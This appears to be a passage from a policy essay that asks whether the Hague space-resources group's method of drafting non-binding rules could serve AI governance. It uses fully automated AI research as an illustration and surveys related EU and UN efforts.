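Riordan and colleagues give the Building Blocks more credit, calling them "a key reference for negotiations" in the UN working group. They analyzed the papers that governments and observers submitted in 2022 and 2023, along with reports and recordings. They coded government and observer material separately, grouped the results by theme, and matched the themes to four scenarios for the future of space from an earlier model by Yap and colleagues.

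In the "space cartel" scenario, governments back a few powerful companies, and whoever arrives first gets the resources. Riordan and colleagues put the positions of Russia, Belarus and China under this scenario because those delegations were warning against it. All three wanted the UN working group to elaborate on non-appropriation and benefit-sharing. China pressed for effective government supervision of private companies. Russia wanted resources to keep their international status after extraction, which is close to the opposite of block 8, under which a company can own the resources it extracts.

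Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Belgium and other Western countries mostly fell under "open space", a scenario with many competing actors, market mechanisms and several levels of regulation. The study finds that the Building Blocks were central to their positions. Most non-Western countries wanted safeguards against "first come, first served", which is roughly how Radi interprets the group's scheme for priority rights. This may explain why priority rights made no progress, though the study does not test that.

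The countries and observers at the UN talks had some common ground. None asked for a freeze on mining, and many called for benefits to be shared fairly. All seven observer organisations were based in the United States or Europe, so the non-governmental side of the talks was even less representative than the Hague group had been.

The "key reference" claim needs some caution. Its footnote cites Leiden University's page about the group, so the claim rests on the host's own account, not on the coding. Most of the coded papers also predate the first UN draft, so they cannot show what went into it. The coding supports a narrower claim, that the Building Blocks were a reference point for one side. This is a serious limitation in a body that works by consensus, because Russia and China must also accept the result.

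### Did state sponsorship make the difference?

The Outer Space Institute, a network of experts based in Canada, also wrote rules for space mining outside the UN. It issued the Vancouver Recommendations on Space Mining in April 2020, five months after the Building Blocks. The two documents make a useful comparison because they cover the same subject and appeared close together, but only the Building Blocks had two governments promoting them.

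The Outer Space Institute's *Core Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2024) did reach the UN working group. It is a short submission meant to help the chair and vice-chair identify principles that already exist. But as an observer's paper, it had a weaker claim to attention than a member state's. The 2023 comparison of four texts had no column for the Vancouver Recommendations, and the introduction proposed in July 2025 does not mention them. Observers also miss some of the bargaining. At the April 2026 session, the Legal Subcommittee's chair asked any observers present to leave before member states discussed the session's report.

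Sponsorship probably explains much of why delegates knew the Building Blocks better, but not which of their ideas survived. Priority rights had the same two sponsors as the safety-zone clause but do not appear even in Part 2's proposed principles. The March draft also has bracketed references to environmental impact assessments and the concerns of indigenous peoples, neither of which the Building Blocks mention.

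The two texts also differed in ways unrelated to who submitted them. The Hague group spent nearly four years drafting, had officials among its members, and produced numbered provisions that a UN drafter could copy with few changes. Even with a government sponsor, the Vancouver Recommendations might have been harder to use.

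## Can the same method work for AI?

No published proposal on AI governance appears to name the Hague group as its model. The closest is a suggestion by Carson Ezell for the Space Futures Initiative, which studies humanity's long-term future in space, that methods such as adaptive governance could be tested in space before being applied to AI. But nobody has yet mined in space under rules like the Building Blocks, so AI policymakers have no results to use. *Space law at a crossroads*, a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes lunar and asteroid mining as moving from theory to planning.

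Writers on AI who look to space usually pick the Outer Space Treaty, not the Building Blocks. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, argued that the treaty's narrowness was a strength because governments agreed on a foundation before anyone had walked on the Moon, without waiting until they could predict everything. She acknowledged that it does not account for companies such as SpaceX. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, lists the treaty among eleven models, alongside the International Monetary Fund and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reviews Harding's later book and finds space a curious example for her case for public participation, since private interests now drive space exploration. All three discuss a treaty between governments, which is evidence about making rules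 early but not about mixed drafting groups.

Much of the research on precedents for AI leaves out space. RAND examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) covers five security agreements, none of them about space. But a precedent can be useful without closely matching AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and concludes that it is worth learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finding that the Hague group's method would fail for AI would be useful in the same way.

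### The argument for copying the Hague group

The case for a Hague-style group on AI needs four premises:

1. Rules are easier to agree on before interests harden.
2. A mixed group has expertise that diplomats lack.
3. A non-binding text is quick to write.
4. States can adopt the text later.

80,000 Hours argues in *Space governance* that arms control may be easiest before anyone has built or tested the weapon. It also suggests that countries may be more willing to put self-interest aside on matters far in the future, though it isn't sure this happens in practice.

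The Hague group's experience gives only modest support. Its members argued over compulsory payments years before anyone could earn money from mining, and the same division reappeared at the UN. Governments can evidently form firm interests before an industry exists, based on who they expect to benefit. AI also has an existing industry. Chesterman reports that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked in 2022, and that governments outside the EU have been wary of new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

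Nuclear history suggests that the earliest moment to seek agreement is not always the best. Hatz describes how plans for international control of atomic energy were seriously considered between 1944 and 1951, partly because the bomb had shocked everyone, but then failed. She reports one interpretation that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. A danger that everyone can see may therefore help agreement more than an early start. Early drafting would still be useful because governments would have a text ready in a crisis, when they may have little time to write one.

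The argument from expertise is stronger for AI than it was for space, because governments have run space agencies for decades, whereas much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI systems is inside a few companies. Chesterman adds that UN bodies are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and often strongly opposed to it. In its first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, the General Assembly merely encouraged the private sector to follow the law. A Hague-style group could include both company researchers and government officials.

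AI companies would also join such a group with far more at stake than the mining companies in the Hague group, which hoped to have an industry one day. AI companies are already competing to lead theirs. They would know more than any other participant about the activity being discussed and would have the most to lose from strict rules. The objection about representation would be at least as serious as it was for the Hague group. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's finding that the seven G7 countries were party to all of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries were party to none.

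The Hague group took nearly four years to produce twenty short provisions, which is fast only by the standards of COPUOS. Governments don't have to ratify a non-binding text, but its drafters still have to agree on it.

Non-binding work on AI has a better record of later adoption than the Hague group's work on space. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. He describes a similar path for the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. A committee first consulted companies, researchers and others, then published a non-binding paper on "possible elements" of a legal framework, much as the Hague group did for space.

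The EU took five years to get from guidelines to binding law, but states at the UN are still negotiating non-binding principles seven years after the Hague group adopted the Building Blocks. The EU's experts wrote for institutions that could pass a law without every member state's consent, whereas any state can hold up a text at COPUOS. The quality of the drafting probably explains little of the difference. A Hague-style group on AI should therefore consider who will receive its text before it works on the wording.

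Even a well-received text may change little until it becomes law. Pasqua warns that companies and states may ignore voluntary guidelines when commercial and political pressures are strong, and both are strong in AI.

### Where AI differs from space mining

AI is already widely used and attracts enormous investment, while space mining had no industry to regulate. This makes agreement harder, because a rule may threaten a product that people pay for. But it also helps drafters, who could check a proposed clause against what AI companies do, whereas the Hague group had to imagine how mining crews might get in each other's way.

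The existing law also differs. When the Hague group wrote that states should authorise and supervise their companies, it was repeating a duty that all the major space powers had already accepted in the Outer Space Treaty. AI has no global equivalent, so a group that wrote the same provision for AI would be asking governments to take on a new obligation.

The Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* proposes applying the space rule to cyber operations. One would ask which state an attack came from and whether that state had authorised it, supervised it or made a real effort to prevent it, instead of tracing the attack to a particular person. A similar rule might work for harm by AI systems, but the space rule has difficulties. States are strictly liable only for damage on Earth or to aircraft. For damage in space, a claimant may have to prove fault, which is hard after a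 collision between satellites. Proving what caused an AI system's behaviour could well be harder.

Other countries can't see what a company's AI systems are doing in a data centre as easily as they can see a rocket launch. This matters because the Building Blocks rely heavily on governments to report on their own companies. Block 20, for example, suggests monitoring the framework through "reports of States". Wasil and colleagues describe the problems with a similar arrangement in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The convention failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which was revealed by defectors. The United States rejected one proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information, and AI companies would surely raise the same objection.

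Speed is another difference between space and AI. *Influencing United Nations Space Governance*, a post arguing for adaptive governance at the UN, notes that space has nothing like a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in AI capabilities that leaves little time to respond. A year's delay in writing mining rules does little harm while nobody is mining. Mass-market AI chatbots, by contrast, all appeared in the seven years since the Hague group finished its work.

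### An illustration: fully automated AI research

Supporters of early drafting can reply that space mining should be compared with a single AI activity that has not fully arrived, not with AI in general. The Hague group picked one activity that nobody could yet carry out, instead of writing rules for all of space, where companies had been running satellites for decades.

Fully automated AI research is a good candidate for this method. AI systems would choose, run and assess the experiments that produce their successors, with no person directing the work. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which each generation of systems builds a better one. AI research is already partly automated, though the Hague-style group described here is hypothetical.

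*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives figures on how far this automation has progressed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Some experts think full automation could come within the next few years. The remaining work may be harder to automate, so the rise from 1% to 26% is not a reliable guide to future progress. Even so, the automation of AI R&D is much further along than space mining was in 2016.

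An AI group modeled on the Hague group might also have about thirty members. The Hague consortium managed without a Chinese partner, but an AI group would need officials and company researchers from both the United States and China, since rules that left out either country's developers would achieve little. The other members would be independent testers, academics, critics of the technology and officials from countries without a leading AI company. A university could host the group, and a diplomat from a middle-sized country could chair it if that country was willing to promote the text afterwards.

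Block 11.1, on prior review, would carry over well. Before a company handed its research to AI systems, its government would require a review of whether the company could do so safely. The drafters would have to name an outside reviewer, which the Hague group did not do. Otherwise, the company with the most to gain might assess itself.

They would also have to define when a company has decided to automate its research. A mining mission has a launch date, but a company can automate its research a few percent at a time and never formally decide to automate all of it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards. This definition would probably be the group's most useful product.

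**Advance notification.** Under block 14(b), governments would announce an activity beforehand in an international database. The block would need changes for AI, because block 18 makes that database public, and competitors could learn from a notice how far a company had got. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how AI companies are working towards self-improving systems while warning of the dangers. Confidential notice to other governments or to an international body seems more realistic, though a government worried about a rival might not want to give even that.

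The substance of Block 5, on state supervision, would apply to AI, but only as a proposal for new law. The Hague group did not settle which state is the "appropriate" one, and drafters of an AI version would face the same question, since a company might have its headquarters in one country and its computers in another.

**Staged rules.** Adaptive governance suits a field that changes this fast, provided that the rules don't change on a fixed schedule. A review every two years would have been useless between March and August 2026. The group could instead link duties to measurements, so that a company doing 25% of its research with little supervision would face stricter requirements than one doing 1%. Companies would then have a reason to report low numbers, so someone would have to check them.

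**Priority rights** would not carry over to AI. They exist because two companies cannot dig up the same ice, but companies can run the same kind of AI research at once without using up anything at a shared site. An exclusive right to automate research would also reward whoever got there first, giving companies another reason to hurry. The Hague group's advice to take "particular account" of pioneers has the same problem.

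### What a consensus group could agree on

A more basic difficulty with this illustration is that the Hague group set out to help an industry start. Block 1 calls for an "enabling environment", and Luxembourg and the Netherlands recall discussions about a regime that "would encourage pioneers" while still being inclusive. Opposition to mining itself was not a serious obstacle even at the UN, where Riordan and colleagues found no calls for a freeze.

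The main dispute over automated AI research is whether to do it at all. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. He was responding for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI. Civil society groups also asked for limits in *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), issued during the UN General Assembly that September.

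*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* is a draft agreement from researchers under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. Monitoring AI chips would help each side check that the other was complying. The draft could include a clear prohibition partly because it did not need any AI company's consent. A group that included those companies and worked by consensus would almost certainly be unable to agree on such a prohibition.

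An AI working group might still reach a modest but useful agreement on review and notification. Companies could accept both as conditions for going ahead, and people who want a halt could support them because governments can't stop an activity they don't know about.

An AI group would have to finish in much less time than the Hague group took. If it started in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would finish in late 2030, by which time AI companies may have fully automated their research. It would be better to draft four or five provisions in six months than to spend four years on twenty, as the Hague group did.

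80,000 Hours warns that early rules for space may lock in a worse framework than people could design later, or that later events, such as the development of powerful AI, may make those rules irrelevant. A text based on how companies do research in 2027 would face both risks, which is another reason to keep it short and easy to replace.

### AI efforts that already exist

Several AI efforts of 2025 and 2026 have something in common with the Hague group, though each lacks part of the combination.

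| Effort | Who takes part | What it produces | Use in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts as drafters, with companies, academics, civil society and EU governments | A voluntary code | Companies can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Unofficial international dialogues on AI | Technical experts from richer and poorer countries | Joint statements and proposed practices | Some influence on official talks, but no known law |
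| Institute for Security and Technology's initiative on self-improvement | A non-profit that works with technologists, officials and industry | Analysis of thresholds and safeguards | None known |

The EU code, published in July 2025, has the clearest legal effect. Its drafters finished it in under a year. The process reversed the Hague group's order of work, because legislators first settled the basic duties in the AI Act, which provided for the code, and then left a mixed group to work out the details. The drafters therefore did not have to find a government to adopt their text. However, this method depends on a legislature, and no global legislature exists.

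The unofficial dialogues are closer to the Hague group in reach. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits them with statements on preventing misuse and loss of control that informed later official negotiations. Participants have also discussed registering models and setting thresholds for computing power. Their influence is real but hard to measure, like the Hague group's influence on the UN drafts.

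A global text would also need a forum to consider it, and the obvious one is the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that the Dialogue produce a single framework with annexes for governments to negotiate, instead of another declaration of principles. A Hague-style group could draft a short annex on automated research. Governments would still have to agree to it, and the countries whose companies lead in AI would have the most reason to refuse.
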